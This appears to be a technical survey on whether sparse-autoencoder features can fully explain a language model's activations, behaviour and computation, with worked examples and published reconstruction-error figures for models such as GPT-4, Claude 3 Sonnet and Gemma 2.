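# Completeness of feature-based explanations: can interpretable features account for everything a model does?

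## Background: features, dictionaries and what they leave over

A feature-based explanation of a neural network accounts for what the network does in terms of features, which are properties that the network represents internally and that a person could in principle name, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Such explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. Since 2023, researchers have mostly looked for features by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Every explanation built on this approximation leaves something out, and whether it can count as complete depends on what and how much is missing.

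### Activations, layers and neurons

The networks at issue are mainly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the list. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their output to the list and overwrite nothing:

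after attention = before + attention(before, earlier tokens)

after the layer = after attention + MLP(after attention)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the list of numbers at one place in the network while it processes one token. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions.

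Inside the MLP, a matrix turns the input into a new list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix turns the result into the MLP's output. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in the middle list is a neuron. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are special coordinates. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because rotating the stream leaves the model unchanged if the weights that read it undo the rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such special coordinates a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Having a privileged basis gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something.

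Some neurons respond mostly to one kind of thing. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, many early neurons detect curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An explanation that listed a model's neurons would be full of them, and nobody could use it to reason about the model.

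### Superposition

The leading account of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together and a ReLU can filter out much of the small noise.

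Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in very small networks. They made up n features with known values x and trained a network to compress them into m < n numbers, h = Wx, and recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), quantifies the ReLU's effect for two sparse features in one dimension. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least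 half of each feature's variance unexplained.

None of this proves that superposition is why real neurons are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons are also polysemantic without superposition if the features are at right angles to each other but their directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

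Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four equally likely features each call for a different next token and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on the first or the second, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The second neuron predicts better, so training favours it. Superposition still became the working assumption behind dictionary methods, though there is now a serious case for going back to neurons.

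### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder does this in four steps.

The encoder takes an activation x of n numbers and computes m new numbers, Wx + b, with m much larger than n. These are the pre-activations. A sparsity rule then sets most of them to zero and leaves a list f₁, …, fₘ. Each of the m units is a latent, and fᵢ is the value of latent i on this token. The decoder holds one direction dᵢ for every latent and adds them up in proportion, with a constant vector c:

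x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Finally, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions over a very large number of activations from the frozen model, so as to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version x̂, S is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Nobody supplies labels. Whatever the autoencoder misses goes into one last symbol:

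x = x̂ + e

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction (the part that the dictionary accounts for) and e is the reconstruction error. The equation holds however good or bad the dictionary is, because e is defined as x − x̂.

In a toy example, the activation is x = (1, 2) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and all constants are zero. The pre-activations are the dot products of x with each direction, which are 1, 2 and 2.2. A plain ReLU keeps all three because they are positive, and the decoder returns (2.32, 3.76). This is much larger than x because the directions overlap, so the sum counts the same content more than once. Some latents therefore have to be set to zero, and the main architectures differ in how they do this.

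The oldest of these, which Bricken and colleagues used, keeps the ReLU and makes S the sum of the latent values. This L1 penalty grows with the size of the values as well as their number, so it shrinks them. Suppose only the third latent is active and λ is 0.4. The most accurate value is 2.2, but training would settle on 2.0, because lowering the value by 0.2 reduces the penalty by 0.08 and adds only 0.04 to the squared error.

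Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) brought TopK to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the third latent keeps its full value of 2.2, the reconstruction is (1.32, 1.76) and the error is (−0.32, 0.24). The error's squared length is 0.16, compared with 5 for the activation. A fixed k gives simple tokens as many latents as complex ones, so Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch and let the number of latents vary between tokens.

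*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own threshold. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged. In this example, a threshold of 2.1 gives the same answer as TopK. An ordinary ReLU would need biases of −1 and −2 to set the first two latents to zero, and those biases would distort every other input. On the activation (0, 5), for instance, the second latent would be 3 instead of 5. The JumpReLU penalty is the number of active latents. Averaged over tokens, this count is called L0, which most papers report. Penalizing the count makes training difficult because a tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the slope of the average loss from examples whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around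 the threshold.

All these designs face the same trade-off. For a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active latents generally mean a larger error.

### Latents and features

In the toy case, the activation (1, 2) equals both 1·d₁ + 2·d₂ and ⅔·d₂ + 5⁄3·d₃ exactly. The reconstruction error is zero for both pairs of latents, so it can't be used to tell which pair, if either, matches what the network stored.

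A latent is a unit in a trained dictionary, while a feature belongs to the model under study. Much of the literature uses one word for both. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, calls the hidden units features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for the number and "concept" for the human-readable property.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A property that people understand" excludes anything a model has discovered that people don't yet understand. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular.

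The number of latents in a dictionary is not a count of features, because one feature can be spread over several latents and many latents do nothing. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million ever became active. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents were inactive when they took no steps to prevent it.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train it to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so that its latents stand in for the layer's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder as also reading an MLP's input, but learning to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

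### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made a full inventory of a model's features look possible. They took a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", and trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied the dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely.

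Many of these latents responded very specifically to one kind of input. One fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent, and the closest match fired on a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start and gave it its own dictionary, which contained a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two. This is good evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses, but it is a hand-picked example, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, chosen because script is easy to check.

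They also tested how much of the layer the whole dictionary covers by replacing the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Its predictions worsened 21% as much as they did when the activations were set to zero, so the latents recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. These results were exciting because one could browse the whole dictionary, most of its latents were readable, and together they recovered most of the layer's contribution.

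Bricken and colleagues were cautious about these figures, which they introduced as bearing on the question they were "least able to answer". They expected each further bit of recovered loss to take more and more features. The number of features for a single concept could also grow with the dictionary. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text), the 4,096-latent one had three, and the next size up had many more. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would settle on some ideal set of "true features", but nobody has reached that limit.

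Dictionaries grew larger, and in 2024 Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. Enthusiasm has since declined. Peng and colleagues recount that simple baselines outperformed latents at detecting and steering concepts chosen in advance, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave dictionary learning a lower priority. Peng and colleagues still defend it for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify.

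Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to how the error falls as dictionaries grow, and the fits improved substantially when they included a floor, an amount of error that no number of extra latents would remove at a given sparsity. They were not sure what causes the floor, but suggested unstructured noise or other kinds of structure in the activations. Later candidates include features that are curved or active on most tokens.

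A dictionary can reconstruct activations with zero error only if it stops explaining them. If the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial. An infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, but it would then be a lookup table. In any dictionary sparse and small enough to be worth reading, the error e is never zero.

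## What it would mean to explain a model completely

A dictionary's features always leave some reconstruction error, so anyone who claims that they explain a model must mean that they explain it well enough in some respect. Four respects matter: how well the features reconstruct the activations, how well they preserve the model's outputs, whether there is an account of how each feature follows from earlier ones, and whether the features' descriptions are true and informative enough. A dictionary can do well in one respect and badly in another.

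### Four standards

Reconstruction is the easiest to check. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.01 means the latents explain 99% of the variance. A dictionary meets the reconstruction standard if its FVU is below some agreed limit.

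Researchers check the behaviour standard by comparing the model's outputs with and without splicing, which means running the model with x̂ in place of x at one layer, as Bricken and colleagues did. If p(t) is the model's next-token prediction after text t, and p̂(t) is its prediction with splicing, the standard requires the distance between the two predictions to stay below a limit.

To meet the computation standard, an explanation must describe the steps between features. If f is the list of latent values at one layer and g the list at a later layer, the explanation must state a rule R such that g ≈ R(f). The rule must also hold when someone changes f by hand. If R predicts that removing one early latent will halve a later one, then removing the early latent in the network must halve the later one. Formal tests of circuits check rules of this kind. An ordinary dictionary contains no such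 rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that dictionary learning breaks up the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself.

The description standard requires every latent to have a description that is both true and sufficient. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description can cover what activates a component or what happens as a result, and should preferably cover both. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) counts a description as sufficient if a person can rebuild the component from it alone, to within a stated tolerance. "A mathematical function" fails this test because it describes every component equally well.

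### Where the standards come apart

Suppose a model's activation at some layer has two coordinates, A and B, which vary independently around zero. A has a variance of 99 and B has a variance of 1. The rest of the model ignores A and answers "yes" if B is above zero and "no" otherwise. The two answers are equally common.

A dictionary that contains only direction A reconstructs the activation (a, b) as (a, 0). The error is b, which accounts for 1% of the total variance, so the dictionary explains 99%. But when this reconstruction is spliced into the model, the component along B is always zero and the model answers "no" to everything. Setting the whole activation to zero has the same effect, so the dictionary preserves none of the behaviour. A dictionary that contains only direction B reconstructs the activation as (0, b). It explains 1% of the variance but leaves every answer unchanged.

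The two standards disagree because variance measures how much activations vary along a direction, while the model's later weights determine whether that variation affects the output. If activations along direction A were a thousand times smaller, the model would still give the same answers, but A's share of the variance would fall from 99% to about 0.01%. Only an error of exactly zero guarantees the same outputs. You can't tell from the average size of a nonzero error whether it lies in a direction the model uses.

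Preserving the outputs does not account for the computation either. The dictionary with direction B preserves every answer but doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at B. Splicing can't reveal this gap, because the model's own layers still perform all the computation before and after the splice. Identical outputs also don't determine which steps produced them. Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two different algorithms would give the same answer on every input. One compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results, while the other compares the first pair and does everything else in a single step. Sharkey and colleagues give a real case, a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might do such sums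 with simple carries, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

An exact account of a model's steps can still lack descriptions of the latents involved. For example, a later latent might equal ReLU(0.8f₃ + 1.2f₉ − 0.5) on every input, even though nobody knows what the third and ninth latents respond to.

Gauderis and colleagues argue that if every component's description is good enough to rebuild that component, the rebuilt components together must reproduce the behaviour of the whole model. This is guaranteed only if each component is rebuilt exactly, since small errors can grow as they pass through many steps. It also requires descriptions of every part of the model, including whatever the dictionary missed. A dictionary with only one latent, for Arabic script, would explain very little of the model even if that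 latent were described perfectly.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Training a sparse autoencoder shows that some sparse set of directions reconstructs the training data with little error, but not that the directions correspond to a unique set of concepts. A description that predicts when a latent is active on new text doesn't show what the latent does. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that shows only the effect of that particular removal on the prompts tested, and removing other circuits might have the same effect.

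### What a claim has to specify

Each standard contains an average, a distance or a limit, so a number means little until someone fills these in.

Whether an explanation counts as complete depends first on the inputs used to test it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on text in chat format had them. A test on ordinary text would not have revealed the gap. The inputs can also include altered internal states. Gauderis and colleagues note that measuring faithfulness on natural data shows only that the explanation matches what the model normally does, while measuring it under interventions also tests cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be distinguished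 only with a magnet. Joshi and colleagues therefore want a claim to specify the exact quantity it concerns, the interventions it covers and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot rule out.

The next choice is whether to measure completeness on average or in the worst case. An explanation of the one-layer model that was useless on Arabic script and perfect on everything else would still be right on 99.87% of tokens. That counts as nearly complete only if nobody needs to know what the model does with Arabic. The worst case matters for safety work, which often concerns rare inputs.

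The tolerance depends on how one measures distance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an explanation as η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's output by less than a tolerance η. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, and after splicing it gives 51%. If one counts only the top answer, the distance is zero. But the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is about 0.62, close to the 0.69 between complete certainty and a coin toss.

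The last choice is how long the explanation may be. Without a limit, completeness is easy, because the network's own weights fully meet the first three standards. They give the activations, the outputs and every step in between. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, but calls this "not very useful". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about theories of how networks learn. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, since researchers can record every weight and activation during learning. They compare a complete record of this kind to a map that leaves out no detail, which would have to be as large as the place it shows.

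### Description length

One way to limit length is to count it in the same units as error. The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, does this by imagining that someone has to send a message. The sender first transmits a model of the data and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Gauderis and colleagues apply this to explanations of a network:

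length of the network's behaviour = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

They call the first term on the right complexity and use the second to measure faithfulness. A faithful explanation needs few corrections.

For example, suppose the behaviour to explain is a million yes/no answers, half of them "yes". A short rule gets 99% of them right and a longer rule gets 99.9% right. The sender corrects a rule by listing its exceptions, which takes about 8 bits per exception for the short rule and 11 for the longer one.

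| Explanation | Its length in bits | Exceptions | Corrections in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 100 | 10,000 | 81,000 | 81,100 |
| Longer rule | 5,000 | 1,000 | 11,400 | 16,400 |
| List of every answer | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A million network weights, 16 bits each | 16,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 16,000,000 |

The longer rule has the smallest total because its extra 4,900 bits save almost 70,000 bits of corrections. The list and the weights need no corrections, but each is far longer than this rule and its corrections combined.

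Gauderis and colleagues let the user set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, instead of minimising the sum of the two terms. Statisticians minimise the sum because their data are noisy and they don't know the true source, but with a neural network the exact answer is available. In the example, someone who needs 98% agreement would choose the short rule, and someone who needs 99.5% would choose the longer one. Only the list and the weights reach 100%, and the list covers only those million inputs.

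It is hard to measure the length of an explanation that a person is supposed to understand. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the length of a description of the components and their connections, and the length of a description relating the components to concepts the reader already has. Breaking a model into simpler parts shortens the first description but can lengthen the second, for instance if the new parts encode concepts nonlinearly. Under their parsimony criterion, such a change improves the explanation only if it shortens the first description by at least as much as it lengthens the second.

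How hard it is to relate parts to concepts depends on the reader, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Gauderis and colleagues propose giving shorter codes to structures that people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This relies on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Their proofs don't assume the conjecture, but if it is false, a short explanation may still be unreadable. Description length is therefore good for ruling out explanations like the raw weights, but less useful for choosing between explanations of similar length that appeal to different readers.

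### Which mappings to allow

An explanation also needs a mapping between its elements and what they correspond to in the network. It is easy to overlook how much the explanation's fit to the network can depend on this mapping.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the task with four objects, the base might have two matching pairs, and the source might have a first pair that doesn't match. The tester runs the algorithm on the base but overwrites one variable, "the first pair matches", with its value from the source, which changes the algorithm's answer from "yes" to "no".

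The tester then does the same in the network. An invertible function called an alignment map re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The tester copies those coordinates from the source run into the base run, converts the result back into an ordinary activation and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of input pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

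Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the alignment map, almost any algorithm passes this test on almost any network. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
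- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because the map can effectively carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network is doing. If every activation identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's answer from the activation. If every output is also reachable, the map can then turn each swapped state into an activation that produces that answer.

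This also happens in practice, with maps that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, it perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing. It also matched the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's ability during training.

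The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. In another experiment, on the task with four objects, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried. They attribute this to their nonlinear map being too small.

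The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object counts as running almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a system implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted mappings. That class can also be too narrow. They describe a network trained on the four-object task in which no grouping of individual neurons matched the expected algorithm, but a simple rotation of the activations revealed it.

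Anyone who claims that features explain a model should specify which maps they allow, and these should be too simple to perform the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Judging explanations by description length leads to the same trade-off, because the map is part of the explanation and its length should count. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control, since a map that succeeds there has learned the task itself.

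Linear maps are safer but can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the grammatical gender of the subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so, like direction A, it affects nothing. A different direction controls the next verb, which is plural when the value along that direction is above zero. Suppose that the neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that the verb direction is −1 for both. If we copy the position along a line halfway between the two directions from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence, both coordinates increase by 2. The verb direction goes from −1 to +1, and the verb becomes plural. This makes gender seem to control the verb, even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

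Something similar happens in Llama-3.1-8B with the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. A rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates controlled the tens digit as if switching the carry on and off. But removing those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The supposed carry feature hardly seems necessary for addition, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a feature, even with linear maps.

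A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations as a sum of fixed directions, so its decoder is already a restricted mapping. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a single latent could still combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs.

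## Measuring how much of the activations the features reconstruct

Testing a dictionary against the reconstruction standard requires a sample of text, the model's activations on that text and the dictionary's reconstructions of those activations. The test produces a single number, which depends heavily on how many latents are active, how one averages over tokens and which layer the activations come from.

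### Error, variance and the number of active latents

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error (MSE) divided by the variance of the activations. The division matters because the MSE depends on scale. If every activation and every reconstruction doubled, the MSE would quadruple even though the dictionary was no worse. Always guessing the average activation would give an FVU of 1. Many papers report the explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

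Gao and colleagues call the FVU "normalized MSE". *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same name for a different ratio, which divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, without first subtracting the average activation. This can make the same dictionary look much better. Suppose the MSE is 20, the variance is 100 and the average activation has a squared length of 300. The FVU is 20 / 100 = 0.20. The average squared length of the activations is 100 + 300 = 400, and 20 / 400 = 0.05.

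The other number to report is L0, the average number of active latents per token. An error figure without it is hard to interpret, because a dictionary can nearly always lower its error by using more latents. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They trained TopK dictionaries with different numbers of latents n and different numbers of active latents k, and fitted one formula to all the errors:

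error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values for the FVU:

| Active latents per token | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Unlimited latents |
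|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times as wide lowers the error of 0.42 by 0.12. Keeping the small dictionary but letting it use four times as many latents per token lowers the error by 0.08, about two-thirds as much, and takes far less compute to train. The result is harder to read, though, because a person has to make sense of 128 latents on every token. Errors should therefore be compared only between dictionaries with the same L0, and a low error reported without an L0 may just come from a dictionary that isn't very sparse.

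### What an average over tokens can hide

A few unusual tokens can dominate the FVU. Suppose a sample has 99 ordinary tokens with a variance of 100, and the dictionary leaves an average squared error of 20, so the FVU is 0.20. Now add one token whose activation is 100 units from the average, a squared distance of 10,000, and suppose the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. The total squared error is still 99 × 20 = 1,980, but the total variation rises from 9,900 to roughly 19,900. The FVU falls to about 0.10, even though the dictionary reconstructs the 99 ordinary tokens no better than before.

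Real models have tokens like this. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as at other positions. Its squared length is therefore more than a hundred times as large. It is also very easy to reconstruct, perhaps because it is much the same in every text. (Earlier work had found that attention heads use this position as a place to rest when they have nothing to look up.)

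There are several ways to deal with this. Gao and colleagues scale all activations to the same length before training and measuring. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) drops the first 200 tokens of every text, because early tokens are generally easier to reconstruct. One can also compute the ratio of error to variance for each token and average the ratios. In the example, if the 99 ordinary tokens are all alike, this gives 0.198, which is a much fairer summary. All three choices are reasonable, but they give different numbers for the same dictionary, so a difference of a few hundredths between two papers may be due entirely to this choice.

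### Shrinkage and dead latents

Some of the error comes from bad training and doesn't reflect anything about the model. Two faults are common enough to have names.

The L1 penalty described earlier causes shrinkage, in which a dictionary activates the right latents but gives them values that are too small. To detect it, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the values that minimised the error. On average, these values were larger than the encoder's in ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK dictionaries. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the ReLU dictionaries were also worse in other ways.

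People sometimes look for shrinkage by comparing lengths. Engels and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a large public set of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models, and found that its reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. They treat this as a milder form of the same fault. But a reconstruction can be too short without any shrinkage. When the latent values are the best possible ones, the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, so by Pythagoras:

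‖x‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖²

If the error makes up 20% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is √0.8, or about 0.89, times as long as the activation, which is a shortfall of 11%. Missing content alone would therefore be expected to produce roughly the 10% shortfall seen in a dictionary with an FVU of around 0.2, and a test like Gao and colleagues' is needed to determine whether anything else contributes.

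Dead latents are latents that never become active. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents contribute nothing to any reconstruction, so a dictionary with many of them behaves like a narrower one, and its error is higher than its total width would suggest. For the earlier dictionary of 34 million latents, the width to use in comparisons is the 12 million that were alive.

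Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents with two changes to training. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss. This term helps dead latents become active again and requires about 10% more compute. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

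### Published figures

The best-known early result comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the Anthropic paper that did most to popularise the method. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a widely used commercial model. With fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, all three explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

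Since then most of the figures have come from public sets of dictionaries for open models. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to one of these sets, Gemma Scope, gives an explained variance of about 69% with 16 thousand latents and 78% with a million, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60. These figures don't show that the dictionaries are better than Anthropic's, because the models, layers and texts are all different, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

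SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes more than 200 dictionaries trained in the same way on two small models, which made comparison easier. The dictionaries cover seven architectures, three widths and six sparsity levels. According to Shi and colleagues, increasing the number of latents from 4 thousand to 65 thousand improved reconstruction for all seven architectures.

In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues released dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained dictionaries on every layer, with 16 or 65 thousand latents and an L0 of 80 or 160. They describe the explained variance as "consistently substantial" throughout the network, except on the attention output of layer 2, where the dictionaries with 65 thousand latents did badly at both levels of sparsity. Widening a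 dictionary therefore doesn't always improve reconstruction. The researchers suggest that the extra latents there mostly split features into fragments and made training harder.

He et al. also found that L0 had little effect on explained variance, but they only compared L0 values of 80 and 160, averaged over all layers. The GPT-4 formula, with 65 thousand latents, predicts that this doubling would lower the error by only about 0.04, so this finding and the GPT-4 results could easily both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

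### Whether wider dictionaries close the gap

If a fifth to a third of the variance is missing, the obvious remedy is more latents. The formula for GPT-4 already suggests that this helps less and less. For a fixed number of active latents it has the form

error = A × n^(−α) + B

which is a power law plus a constant. The exponent α says how fast the removable part of the error falls, and B is what remains. At k = 32, α is about 0.16, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the removable part. At k = 128 it removes about 14%.

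Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, again at an L0 of about 60. Shi and colleagues give the result as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

| Latents | FVU |
|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 |

The first 64-fold increase in width removes about 9% of the variance from the error, and the next thousandfold increase removes 3% more. That second increase could also take something like 90,000 times as much computing. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grows with the dictionary's width (n) roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary a thousand times as wide needs about 90 times as many tokens. Each token also takes up to a thousand times as much computing to process.

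The extra latents in a larger dictionary also don't seem to be concentrated on the tokens with the most error. Engels and colleagues found that a small dictionary's error on each token predicts a larger dictionary's error on the same token very well. The larger dictionary does slightly better on most tokens, but both do poorly on the same ones.

Making ordinary sparse autoencoders wider will not alone close the gap on these models in practice. Whether it could in principle depends on whether the constant is real.

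### Whether the constant is a floor

Gao and colleagues did not expect their error curves to need a constant term, because a dictionary of unlimited size could act as a lookup table and bring the error to zero.

They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that a dictionary learns the less structured ones more slowly. Pure noise would be the extreme case, so they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. With k = 32, the error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small's real activations.

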